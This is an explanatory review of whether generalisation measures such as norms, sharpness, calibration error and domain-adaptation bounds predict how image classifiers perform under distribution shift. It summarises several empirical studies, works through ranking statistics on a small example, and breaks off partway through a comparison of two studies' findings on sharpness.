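# How well generalisation measures predict out-of-distribution performance

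## What is a generalisation measure, and how is it tested?

A generalisation measure is a number computed from a trained machine-learning model to predict how well the model will do on data it has not seen. Examples include the size of the model's weights and its accuracy on familiar data. Researchers designed most of these measures for unseen data that resemble the training data. However, people often use models on data that differ from the training data, and a measure that works for similar data may fail there.

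Most of the models studied are neural networks that classify images. Such a network gives an image one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. During training, an algorithm uses labelled examples to adjust the weights gradually and reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

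Large networks can bring the loss on their training examples almost to zero, so a low training loss is little evidence of how well they will do on new examples. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained about two thousand networks. Nearly all of them got more than 99% of their training images right, but their accuracy on new images still varied widely. To measure such differences, developers set aside some examples before training and test the networks on those. These examples are called in-distribution (ID) data because they come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source. Formally, a source is a probability distribution over inputs x and labels y. It has two parts: p(x), how often each input turns up, and p(y|x), how likely each label is for a given input. OOD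 data can differ from the training data in either part.

### Kinds of shift

If a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds is trained on daytime photographs and used at night, its inputs will be darker, but the correct label for each bird will stay the same. This is usually called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), which has the same day-and-night example, defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), stays fixed. In a concept shift, p(x) stays fixed and p(y|x) changes. This would happen if the people who maintain the labels decided to count gulls that nest on city roofs as landbirds, because the same photographs would then have different correct labels.

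The proportions of groups within the data can change too. Waterbirds is an artificial data set built for this case. Its makers cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, giving four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, while the test images split both kinds evenly between the backgrounds. All four groups appear in training, but the two that are rare there make up half of the test images.

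How much this lowers accuracy depends on what the network has learned. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes a harsher version, in which 90% of the training birds match their background but only 10% of the test birds do. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 66% test accuracy, compared with 90% for a reference model whose training images had no link between bird and background. The network had therefore learned something about birds, but it also relied on the background, which is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but not in general.

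*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten data sets with shifts from real applications, formalises the group case. The data consist of domains, such as regions, hospitals or cameras, each with its own distribution. Training and test data mix these domains in different proportions. If every test domain occurs in training, the change is a subpopulation shift. If all the test domains are new, the task is domain generalisation, which means training on several sources to do well on an unseen one. One of the paper's models, which classifies land use from satellite images, had an accuracy of 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, although its training data included both.

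A distribution shift does not always lower performance. Koh and colleagues excluded several other real data sets from their benchmark after finding that performance barely dropped on them, so a benchmark like theirs over-represents harmful shifts by design.

Covariate shift and concept shift are also harder to tell apart in practice than in theory, because which one a network faces depends on the features it uses. In Waterbirds, the correct label given the whole image does not change, which is a covariate shift, but a network that uses only the background faces a concept shift because the relation between background and label has changed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out another problem. Where the OOD inputs lie in a region that the training source never covers, p(y|x) is undefined for that source, so one cannot meaningfully ask whether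 the labelling there has changed. They instead match the two sets of inputs so that moving one set onto the other takes as little movement as possible, then compare the labels of matched inputs, most of which are close neighbours.

### Accuracy and gap are different targets

Performance on OOD data can mean either OOD accuracy, which is the share of OOD examples that a model gets right, or the OOD gap, which is training accuracy minus OOD accuracy.

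Suppose one model gets 99% of its training examples right and 70% of the OOD examples, and a second gets 72% and 60%. Their gaps are 29 and 12 points. The second model has the smaller gap, but the first is ten points more accurate on the OOD examples, and almost anyone who had to use one of the two would want the first. A small gap doesn't imply high OOD accuracy, since even a model that guesses at random has a gap of about zero.

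The gap became the standard target because theory is mostly about the gap, and this choice did little harm in the older studies. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, trained every network until it made no errors on its training data, so ranking the networks by gap or by test error gives the same order. The two rankings can differ when training accuracy varies between models. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, warn that choosing the smallest OOD gap can favour a model with lower accuracy on both the training data and the OOD data. They also track a third quantity, ID test accuracy minus OOD accuracy, which does not include training accuracy. It has the same weakness, because a model that is poor everywhere loses little accuracy under shift.

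### The families of measures

The original reason to expect a network's weights to help predict its error on new data was a kind of theorem called a generalisation bound. Under such a bound, error on new data is, with high probability, no higher than training error plus a term that grows with the complexity of the model. For deep networks, most of these bounds are vacuous, meaning that they only rule out error rates nobody would expect anyway, so researchers kept the complexity terms as measures and gave up the guarantee. The theorems also assume that the new data are ID, so they don't cover OOD data unless someone adds a term for the shift.

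The crudest generalisation measures are parameter counts. A more refined measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. Both depend only on the architecture, so two networks of the same design get the same value even if they were trained differently.

Norms measure the size of the trained weights. Some variants measure how far the weights have moved from their starting values, or multiply the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch its input). Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to show why it is odd to treat norms as a cause of good generalisation. Doubling all the classifier's weights changes none of its decisions, but it worsens a bound based on the norm. They describe the norm as a by-product of the data and the training rule that can accompany good generalisation without causing it.

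The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. Jiang and colleagues use the 10th percentile of the margins over the training examples instead of the smallest margin, so that one unusual image does not determine the result. Larger weights inflate the scores and therefore the margins, so many measures divide a norm by the margin.

Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. It has many exact definitions, which do not always agree. PAC-Bayes quantities are closely related to sharpness. They bound the average error of a network with random noise added to its weights, and the bound grows with the distance between the distribution of these noisy weights and a distribution that the analyst chose before seeing the data. A solution with low sharpness tolerates more noise, so it tends to get a better bound.

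Gradient norms are computed from the slope of the loss. Some measures use the size of the slope with respect to the weights, or how much that slope varies between batches of examples. Others use the slope with respect to the input, which shows how strongly a small change in the image changes the loss. This makes them appealing if the OOD images are blurred or noisy.

Information criteria come from classical statistics and add a complexity penalty to a model's misfit. In Akaike's criterion the penalty is twice the number of parameters, so ranking networks by this penalty is the same as ranking them by parameter count. Takeuchi's criterion estimates an effective number of parameters from the slope and curvature of the loss, and Watanabe's estimates it from how much the model's predictions vary under random changes.

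Calibration measures compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. The best known, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A bin with 90% average confidence and 70% accuracy has a difference of 20 percentage points.

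Distances between data sets describe the shift itself. Chen and Xia list the main ones. The H-divergence is large when classifiers of a given type can easily tell the two data sets apart. The maximum mean discrepancy compares averages of many features, and the Wasserstein distance is the least total effort needed to move one set of points onto the other. In the bounds Chen and Xia review, OOD error is at most ID error plus such a distance plus a term for changed labelling. A distance computed on raw images is the same for every model, so it can indicate which of two test sets is likely to be harder, but not which of two models is better. It differs between models only if it is computed on each network's internal representation of the images.

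### What a measure may use

Measures also differ in the data they need, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) uses this criterion to divide the field of OOD evaluation into three categories.

With ID data only, a developer has the trained model, the training data and some held-out ID data, including labels, but no OOD examples. Nearly all the families above can be computed from these, but distances between data sets also require OOD examples.

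With unlabelled OOD data, the developer also has inputs from the new source but no answers for them. For example, a hospital may have its own scans but no diagnoses yet. *ODP-Bench* (2025) defines the task as taking a trained model, a labelled ID validation set and an unlabelled OOD test set, and producing either an estimate of the model's accuracy on the test set or a score that rises with that accuracy. The model's average confidence on the new inputs is about the simplest such score.

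With labelled OOD data, one can measure OOD accuracy directly, subject only to sampling noise. If the true accuracy is 70%, 100 random labelled examples give an estimate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and 400 examples halve that error. A measure that needs labels from the OOD source has to beat this direct estimate. Labels from a different shift don't allow such an estimate, but they can help in choosing a measure. In a side analysis, Nakai and colleagues used labelled results on one set of degraded images to choose measures for another set, and they report those results separately from the ones that used ID data alone.

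A measure that uses the OOD inputs will often predict OOD performance better than one that doesn't, but this is no evidence that the idea behind it is better. Comparisons are fair only between measures that are allowed to use the same information.

### The standard test

Researchers usually test a measure by training many models with different hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (the size of each step in training). They compute the measure for every model, record each model's performance on the test data, and compare how the two rank the models. They compare rankings because the raw values mean little on their own. For example, a norm of 3,000 is not an error rate. A measure can also rank models correctly even if it is a vacuous bound.

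*ODP-Bench* notes that the ordering can be of many models on one test set or of one model's results on many test sets. Someone choosing between models needs the first kind. A score can be very good at telling hard test sets from easy ones and still not help with that choice.

Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network at the same training loss. Had they stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in test performance. A measure could then have looked like a good predictor just by tracking the training loss.

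The test statistics are easiest to follow on a small invented case with five models.

| Model | Measure (lower is predicted better) | OOD error | Rank by measure | Rank by OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30% | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 22% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 28% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 35% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 40% | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rho compares the two columns of ranks. With n models and a rank difference d for each, and no ties,

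ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The differences are 2 for model A, 1 for B and for C, and 0 for the rest. Their squares add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that the measure puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs. The measure wrongly puts A ahead of B and C but orders the other eight pairs correctly, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. For either statistic, 1 means the orderings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means there is no association.

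Sign error is the share of pairs in the wrong order, which here is 2 out of 10, or 0.2. When there are no ties, it equals (1 − tau)/2, so it gives the same information as tau on a different scale. Ordering each pair by coin flip would give a sign error of 0.5 on average.

A rho of 0.7 looks respectable. But a developer who trusts the measure will deploy model A, and A is only the third best of five. Normalised regret captures this. It is the distance from the best model to the chosen one, divided by the distance from the best to the worst:

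(30 − 22) / (40 − 22) = 0.44.

A model drawn at random has an average error of 31% and an expected normalised regret of 0.50, so the measure has helped the developer very little. If the errors of A to E were instead 22, 28, 40, 30 and 35%, rho would still be 0.7 and tau 0.6, but A would be the best model and the regret would be zero. Rho and tau weight mistakes at the top and bottom of the ranking equally, but only mistakes at the top affect the choice. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) therefore reports rho alongside a weighted version of Kendall's tau, which it considers better suited to finding the best model.

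Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on the worst model in the pool. Adding a sixth model with 90% error to the table lowers the regret of choosing A from 0.44 to 0.12, although the developer still loses the same eight points. A regret figure should therefore be reported alongside the regret of a random choice from the same pool.

Partial correlation deals with another worry: the measure may only repeat what ID accuracy already reveals. If a is the correlation between the measure and OOD error, b the correlation between the measure and ID error, and c the correlation between ID error and OOD error, then the correlation left after accounting for ID error is

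(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

If the five models in the table have ID errors of 6, 5, 7, 9 and 8%, ID error has a rank correlation of 0.8 with both the measure and OOD error. Controlling for ID error then reduces the measure's correlation with OOD error from 0.7 to 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for a larger sample. A measure can correlate well with OOD performance and still add almost no information beyond ID error, which every developer already has.

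The last statistic, Ψ (psi), is an average of Kendall scores introduced by Jiang and colleagues. They noticed that a measure can get a good tau just by tracking one influential hyperparameter. Depth had a strong effect on generalisation in their experiments, so a measure that reflected only the number of layers in a network, and was otherwise random, would get a tau of 0.362 over all their models. To compute Ψ, one takes a small group of models that differ only in one hyperparameter and calculates tau within the group. One averages tau over all such groups for that hyperparameter, then averages the results over the hyperparameters. The depth-only measure gets a Ψ of 0.11, because it is useless for every hyperparameter except depth. Nakai and colleagues average over all groups in one step, which gives more weight to hyperparameters with fewer settings, so their values are not quite comparable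 with the older ones.

### What the first large ID studies found

Jiang and colleagues applied this method to about 40 measures, using only ID data. They varied seven hyperparameters, with three settings each, and trained the resulting 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Repeat runs and a second data set, of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. The measures were meant to predict the ID gap, so a good one should correlate positively with it.

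Several measures had a negative Ψ, meaning they ranked the networks worse than chance. Parameter count scored −0.154, because larger networks generalised better, and a bound built on spectral norms scored −0.434. The best measures were based on sharpness, and one that scales the change in each weight to that weight's size reached a Ψ of 0.516. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random noise of two percentage points to the true gap and ranked the networks by the result, which gave a Ψ of 0.487. On the plain tau, the noisy gap scored higher than the sharpness measure, at 0.714 against 0.484. The variation of the gradient at the end of training also did fairly well, at 0.292.

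The paper's tables show that an average can hide opposite results. An older version of sharpness has a Ψ of 0.398, an average that includes 0.816 for changes in depth and −0.359 for changes in dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The negative value means that when only dropout changed, the measure ranked networks in the wrong order more often than the right one, so reversing its ranking would have been a better way to choose the amount of dropout.

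Dziugaite and colleagues focused on this problem. They trained networks on the same two data sets and compared pairs of hyperparameter settings that differed in only one respect, such as three layers versus four. For each pair, they trained ten networks per setting with different random starts, which gives 100 comparisons, and computed the sign error for that pair alone. They then looked at the worst pair instead of the average over pairs. Each of the 24 measures they tested predicted the wrong direction in every comparison for at least one pair, even though some had good averages.

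The breakdown by hyperparameter is more useful than the overall result. Most measures correctly tracked the effect of more training data, but in shallow, narrow networks some norm-based measures rose with more data while the true error fell. Nearly all the measures did poorly at predicting the effect of depth. The effect of width was even harder to predict, partly because it was so small. Only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings that differed in width showed a change in error larger than the noise. The earlier study had not filtered out such noise, so chance raised or lowered some of its scores.

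The worst case is a fair test of a theory that claims to explain generalisation, since one clear counterexample is a real problem for an explanation. It is too severe for someone choosing a model, because a measure that fails on one pair in a thousand could still be very useful. That person needs the distribution of sign errors along the hyperparameters they are tuning, which Dziugaite and colleagues also report.

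More recent work on ID data weakens the case for norms. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, changed one training setting at a time in ways that hardly affected test error, and tracked how the measures changed. Their main example is the path norm, which adds up the strength of all the routes through a network and had done well in both earlier studies. With one common training algorithm, it started near 100,000 and fell steadily along with the error as the training set grew. With another algorithm at the same learning rate, it started near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Cutting the second algorithm's learning rate to a tenth raised the value to 100,000 or more.

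A standard PAC-Bayes measure was much steadier under such changes, but it barely differed between easy and hard data sets. Zhang and Louis computed it for networks trained on three data sets of clearly different difficulty, from handwritten digits to CIFAR-10, and got almost the same values for all three. They found that a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data ranked the data sets correctly. But this bound doesn't depend on the trained network or how it was trained, so it has the same value for any two networks of the same design trained on the same data.

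## Do measures from theory and from ID tests predict OOD results?

The best-known bound on OOD error comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested whether this bound can rank real networks. They also tested a range of measures that have no such theorem to support them, using the same networks.

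### The Ben-David bound

The bound applies to a family of classifiers, such as all classifiers that draw a straight line through a given set of features. For any classifier in the family,

OOD error ≤ ID error + d + λ.

The term d is a divergence, which measures how different the ID and OOD inputs look to this family. To compute it, one takes two classifiers from the family and notes how often they disagree on ID inputs and how often they disagree on OOD inputs. The divergence is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair can produce. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) writes it, in slightly different symbols, as

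d = sup | P_ID(h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)) − P_OOD(h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)) |,

where the supremum runs over all pairs h₁, h₂ in the family. It lies between 0 and 1, and computing it takes inputs but no labels.

The term λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of ID error and OOD error that any single classifier in the family can reach. It is zero if the same labelling rule holds for both sources and the family contains that rule. A strong concept shift makes it large, because a classifier that gets the old labels right will get many of the new ones wrong. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), computing λ usually requires some labelled OOD data. The survey also cites Ben-David's remark that when λ is large, no classifier does well on both sources, so training on ID data alone cannot be expected to produce a good one for the OOD data.

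The proof takes three steps. Let h be the trained classifier and h* the one that reaches λ.

1. Whenever h is wrong on an OOD example, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The OOD error of h is therefore at most the OOD error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on OOD inputs.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree on OOD inputs at most d more often than on ID inputs.
3. Whenever they disagree on an ID example, at least one of them is wrong. Their ID disagreement is therefore at most the ID error of h plus the ID error of h*.

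Adding these up gives the ID error of h, plus d, plus the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

The bound can be very loose. With an ID error of 5%, a divergence d of 0.60 and a λ of 0.04, it only guarantees an OOD error of at most 69%, even if the true figure is 8%. A loose bound could still rank models correctly, but d and λ are the same for every classifier in a family, so the bound ranks classifiers that share the same features exactly as ID error does. It can rank models differently from ID error only when their features differ, as they do in neural networks, because each network learns its own.

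### Testing the bound on 12,000 networks

Vedantam and colleagues studied networks trained in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss on the training data, because earlier work had found no clearly better method. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for domain generalisation, and none clearly beat it. Over seven data sets, ordinary training had an average OOD accuracy of 67.0% when models were selected by ID validation accuracy, and 68.9% when they were selected using labelled data from the test domain. So in that benchmark, a perfect replacement for ID accuracy as a selection measure would have gained about two points on average.

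Vedantam and colleagues trained about 12,000 networks on three of these data sets. RotatedMNIST consists of handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 75 degrees, and each angle is a domain. VLCS combines photographs from four collections. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained each network on pooled data from some of a data set's domains and tested it on each of the others. For every choice of training domains, they drew 100 random combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights during training) and dropout. The networks for RotatedMNIST had 386,000 parameters, and those for VLCS and PACS had 25 million.

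They split the data from each test domain in two, using one half to compute the measures and the other to record the OOD error. Many of the measures therefore used OOD inputs, but not their labels.

To apply the bound, they computed the divergence d and λ from each network's own features. The values of λ were mostly small, so a single classifier using those features could have done well on both the training and test domains. The divergences were large, which made the bounds loose.

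With all three terms included, two versions of the bound had Spearman correlations of 0.509 and 0.496 with OOD error, and a version with the simpler H-divergence had a correlation of 0.215. But λ includes the error of a classifier fitted with OOD labels, so these bounds already contain some information about the OOD error they are meant to predict. Without λ, the three correlations fell to 0.152, 0.136 and 0.027.

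ID error alone had a correlation of 0.712. Adding the divergence to it, in line with the theory, made the ranking much worse. This is probably because the divergence was large and varied between networks in ways that had little to do with their OOD error, which hid the useful differences in ID error. Tighter bounds were not reliably better at ranking either. One version was almost tight on RotatedMNIST and had a correlation of 0.422 there, compared with 0.567 on VLCS.

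### Why a large divergence can be harmless

Vedantam and colleagues explain this with a drawing of two data sets that are easy to tell apart but share one good classifier. A numerical version shows what goes wrong. Suppose each input is a point in the plane and the family consists of all straight lines. ID points have horizontal coordinates between −4 and −2, and OOD points between 2 and 4. In both sets, positive points have vertical coordinates between 1 and 2, and negative points between −2 and −1.

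A horizontal line at height zero classifies every point correctly, so λ is 0. A vertical line at zero separates the ID points from the OOD points perfectly, so d is 1. For a classifier with no ID errors, the bound on OOD error is then 0 + 1 + 0, or 100%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed it. The horizontal line is such a classifier, and it makes no errors on the OOD points.

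The same example also shows why the bound can't pick the better of two classifiers. A second classifier could be a tilted line that passes through height 0 at −3 and rises half a unit for each unit to the right. Over the ID points its height runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so it also classifies all of them correctly. Over the OOD points its height is between 2.5 and 3.5, above every point, so it labels them all negative and gets half of them wrong. The two lines have the same ID error, the same divergence and the same λ, but the tilted line has an OOD error of 50% and the other has 0%. They differ in which of the many rules that fit the ID data each happens to follow, and no term in the bound depends on that.

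### Measures without a theorem

Vedantam and colleagues then tried measures that lack such theoretical backing. One was the entropy of the network's predictions on OOD inputs, which is high when the network is unsure and spreads its probability over many classes. The Jacobian norm measures how strongly the network's outputs react to small changes in the input. Fisher alignment compares the directions in weight space that most affect the outputs on ID inputs with those that most affect them on OOD inputs.

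They also combined each measure with ID error in a weighted sum and checked how well the sum ranked the networks. They did this once with the same weights everywhere and once with new weights fitted for each set of environments.

| Measure | Data used besides the model | Alone | With ID error, same weights everywhere | With ID error, weights fitted per environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy on OOD data | Unlabelled OOD | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
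| ID error | Labelled ID | 0.712 | – | – |
| Entropy on ID data | ID | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Fisher alignment | ID and unlabelled OOD | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |
| Jacobian norm | ID or unlabelled OOD | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| Path norm | None | 0.390 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | ID and unlabelled OOD | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| Sharpness | Labelled ID | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |

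All figures are Spearman correlations with OOD error, and they somewhat overstate how well the measures predict it. Each row except ID error shows the best variant of its kind, chosen after the results were known. The researchers also flipped signs where necessary to make every correlation positive, whereas a developer without OOD labels would have to know the right direction in advance.

Only the entropy on OOD data beat ID error on its own. Its lead of 0.734 to 0.712 came entirely from RotatedMNIST, where it scored 0.853 to ID error's 0.744. ID error led on VLCS (0.625 to 0.557) and PACS (0.732 to 0.662). Vedantam and colleagues suggest an explanation for the RotatedMNIST result that makes the lead even less impressive. A network trained on digits turned by 30 to 75 degrees does better on digits turned by 15 degrees than on upright ones. Its ID error is the same for both test sets, while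 its entropy is lower on the easier one. So part of entropy's advantage comes from distinguishing easy test sets from hard ones rather than from choosing between networks.

The Jacobian norm depended even more on the data. Its correlation averaged 0.420, but was 0.83 on RotatedMNIST and about zero on PACS and VLCS, plausibly because the norm measures how a network reacts to small changes in the pixels. Turning a digit by 15 degrees is a fairly modest change of this kind, but replacing a photograph of a dog with a sketch of one is not. The study can't confirm this explanation, because the digit networks also differed from the others in size and design. Fisher alignment had a lower peak correlation but varied less across datasets, with correlations of 0.585 on RotatedMNIST, 0.368 on VLCS and 0.212 on PACS.

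The combined scores look better, and the Jacobian norm reaches 0.834 when the weights are fitted separately for each environment. But fitting those weights requires the OOD errors of other networks in that environment, and the labelled OOD data needed to compute those errors could be used to test a network directly. When the same weights were used in every environment, only three of the measures in the paper's main comparison improved on ID error: entropy on OOD data, the Jacobian norm and a discrepancy based on means and covariances (0.733). Fisher alignment lowered the combined score to 0.092, presumably because its typical values differ between environments.

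Sharpness added almost nothing in either version. The path norm also added almost nothing, and its correlation of 0.390 seems to have come from tracking ID error.

The design of this study probably favoured ID error as a predictor. Every network trained for 5,000 steps, whatever its settings, and the researchers deliberately included settings that gave different levels of performance. If some networks in a pool are clearly bad, they are easy to identify by their ID error. The results are weaker evidence on whether ID error helps to choose between networks that all do well on ID data.

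### From clean images to corrupted ones

The networks in the study by Nakai and colleagues came closer to that situation, since most of them fitted their training data almost perfectly. Nakai and colleagues took the approach of the older ID studies but changed the test images. They trained the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on two altered versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C contains images degraded by corruptions such as noise or blur, and CIFAR-10-P contains short sequences in which a perturbation changes the image slightly from frame to frame. Both keep the original objects and labels.

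They used three convolutional architectures: a simple three-layer network, a 32-layer residual network (ResNet) and Network in Network (NiN), an older design. For each they varied the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed, and for NiN also depth and width. This gave 12,975 finished training runs. They computed 40 measures using only ID data and evaluated them in three stages. First, they calculated each measure's correlation with the gap, using Ψ. Second, they calculated its sign error for pairs of settings that differ in one hyperparameter. Third, they used each measure to choose a network.

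#### Correlation

Some measures that were useless on clean images were informative on corrupted ones. For NiN, the calibration measures had an average Ψ of −0.016 with the ID gap and 0.355 with the OOD gap on CIFAR-10-C, and the gradient-based measures had averages of −0.086 and 0.237. Other measures had a positive Ψ with the ID gap but not with the OOD gap. NiN networks that were more confident on their training images tended to have a larger ID gap (0.172) but a smaller OOD gap (−0.264). A simplified path norm, averaged over the architectures, had a Ψ of 0.138 with the ID gap and −0.017 with the OOD gap.

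The gain for calibration was mostly limited to NiN. On CIFAR-10-C, the average for calibration measures was only 0.044 for the simple network and 0.092 for the ResNet. Even the best measure on this test, a version of sharpness, had a Ψ of only 0.208 over all three architectures. If one ignores ties, it ordered about 40% of the pairs wrongly when only one hyperparameter changed.

The breakdown for weight decay helps explain the reversals. When only weight decay varied, networks with larger weights tended to have a larger gap on clean images (0.295) and a smaller one on CIFAR-10-C (−0.182). Since weight decay shrinks the weights, more of it seems to have narrowed the gap on clean images and widened it on corrupted ones. Measures that rise with weight decay therefore went from predicting the wrong direction of change in the gap to predicting the right one. Plain sharpness went from −0.133 to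 0.225, and expected calibration error from −0.243 to 0.192. The measures used only ID data, so their values were the same in both comparisons, and only the effect of weight decay on the gap changed.

#### Sign error

For NiN on CIFAR-10-C, most measures were poor at comparing learning rates. Many had an average sign error near or above chance level, and for some pairs of learning rates the order was almost always wrong. Comparisons between weight-decay settings were much more reliable, including those made with calibration measures, information criteria and several versions of sharpness. Results on CIFAR-10-P were broadly similar.

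The learning rate is usually among the first settings people tune. A developer who used these measures to choose it would often have gained nothing, even with a measure that looked good on average.

#### Selection

In the last stage, Nakai and colleagues used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 candidate sets. Each set contained the networks of one architecture from one group of training runs, and was paired with one of the two altered test sets as the target. They fixed in advance whether a high or a low value of each measure counted as good, and scored each choice by its normalised regret for the OOD gap.

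The best measure was a version of sharpness. It multiplies the largest rise in loss from adding random noise to the weights by how far the weights have moved from their starting values. The table compares its regret with that of other measures and simple baselines. The main analysis excluded networks with training loss above 0.01, but the last column includes them.

| How the network was chosen | Mean normalised regret, main analysis | Without the filter |
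|---|---|---|
| Sharpness × distance moved | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Plain sharpness | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| ID validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| ID validation loss | 0.435 | 0.370 |
| Distance moved alone | 0.753 | 0.590 |

If the OOD gap in a set of candidate networks ranged from 20 to 50 points, the main analysis implies that choosing a network by the best measure would give a gap about 4 points above the smallest. Choosing by ID validation accuracy would give a gap about 5 points above it, and choosing at random about 12. Validation accuracy, which developers compute anyway, therefore provides most of the improvement over chance.

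The remaining difference between the best measure and validation accuracy may be due to chance. Their 95% intervals overlap widely (0.084 to 0.188 for the best measure, 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy). These intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation treats the 26 sets as independent, although many share an architecture or even the same trained networks. The best measure was also the best of 40 on these sets, so some of its lead is probably luck.

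Validation loss did slightly worse than random choice, even though validation accuracy did well. The two can diverge because a few very confident mistakes raise the loss a lot but hardly affect accuracy. A measure's family was not a good guide to its performance either. One PAC-Bayes quantity, which Nakai and colleagues count among the sharpness measures, had a regret of 0.659.

Calibration measures added little extra information for selection. Nakai and colleagues computed them on the training data, where these networks were almost always right. Calibration error then depends mainly on how far confidence falls short of 100%, which training loss also reflects. After they removed the part of the calibration error that training loss and training error could explain, the remainder still correlated positively with the OOD gap, but using it for selection raised regret from 0.206 to 0.307.

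Results also varied by architecture and corruption severity. For the ResNet, average regret for the calibration, sharpness, gradient and information-criterion families was between 0.307 and 0.350, against 0.364 for random choice. Validation accuracy had a regret of 0.129 at the mildest corruption level and 0.365 at the most severe, while plain sharpness stayed between 0.049 and 0.138 at all five levels. This suggests that ID accuracy becomes less useful as images become more corrupted, but each level had only four to ten candidate sets.

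### What the filter and the target change

Nakai and colleagues state that they did not plan the training-loss filter in advance. It removed about a quarter of the networks, and some conclusions depend on it. With the filter, calibration measures and gradient-based measures had nearly equal average regret (0.223 and 0.221). Without it, calibration measures averaged 0.319 and gradient-based measures 0.239. Calibration error also became a better measure when adjusted for training loss, the reverse of the result with the filter.

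This is probably partly because the target is the OOD gap. Networks that perform poorly everywhere tend to have small gaps, and without the filter the pool includes more of them. Validation accuracy selects against these networks, and its regret rises from 0.178 to 0.300. The leading sharpness measure is low for networks whose weights have barely moved, and its regret falls from 0.132 to 0.071. That improvement may largely come from selecting undertrained networks that nobody would want to use.

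Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that, because they tried to predict the gap, their results don't show which measure to use to pick the network with the highest OOD accuracy. They also limit their conclusions to small convolutional networks and synthetic changes to CIFAR-10 images. Even within that scope, the main correlation runs for CIFAR-10-P used only medium-level Gaussian noise.

### Where the two studies agree, and the disputed case of sharpness

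Despite these differences, the two studies agree on several points. ID accuracy is a strong baseline, and the few measures that beat it do so narrowly or only on some data. Quantities taken directly from theory do poorly. Without λ, the Ben-David bound was almost no help in ranking the networks of Vedantam and colleagues, and a standard PAC-Bayes bound had a regret of 0.556 in the newer study, worse than choosing at random. Measures of sensitivity to the input did well on rotated digits and noisy photographs, where the shift alters the pixels of an otherwise unchanged image, but failed on the larger changes in PACS and VLCS. In both studies, measures that did well on average were often useless for a particular data set, architecture or hyperparameter.

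The two studies had different results for sharpness. Vedantam and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.117 with OOD error, and that adding it to ID error did not improve the prediction. In the selection test by Nakai and colleagues, three of the top four measures were versions of sharpness. The studies used different networks, shifts, definitions of sharpness and pools of models, and neither repeated its analysis under the other's conditions, so the cause of the difference remains uncertain.

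The target is a strong suspect, though, because Vedantam and colleagues predicted OOD error and Nakai and colleagues the OOD gap. The gap is the sum of two parts:

training accuracy − OOD accuracy = (training accuracy − ID test accuracy) + (ID test accuracy − OOD accuracy).

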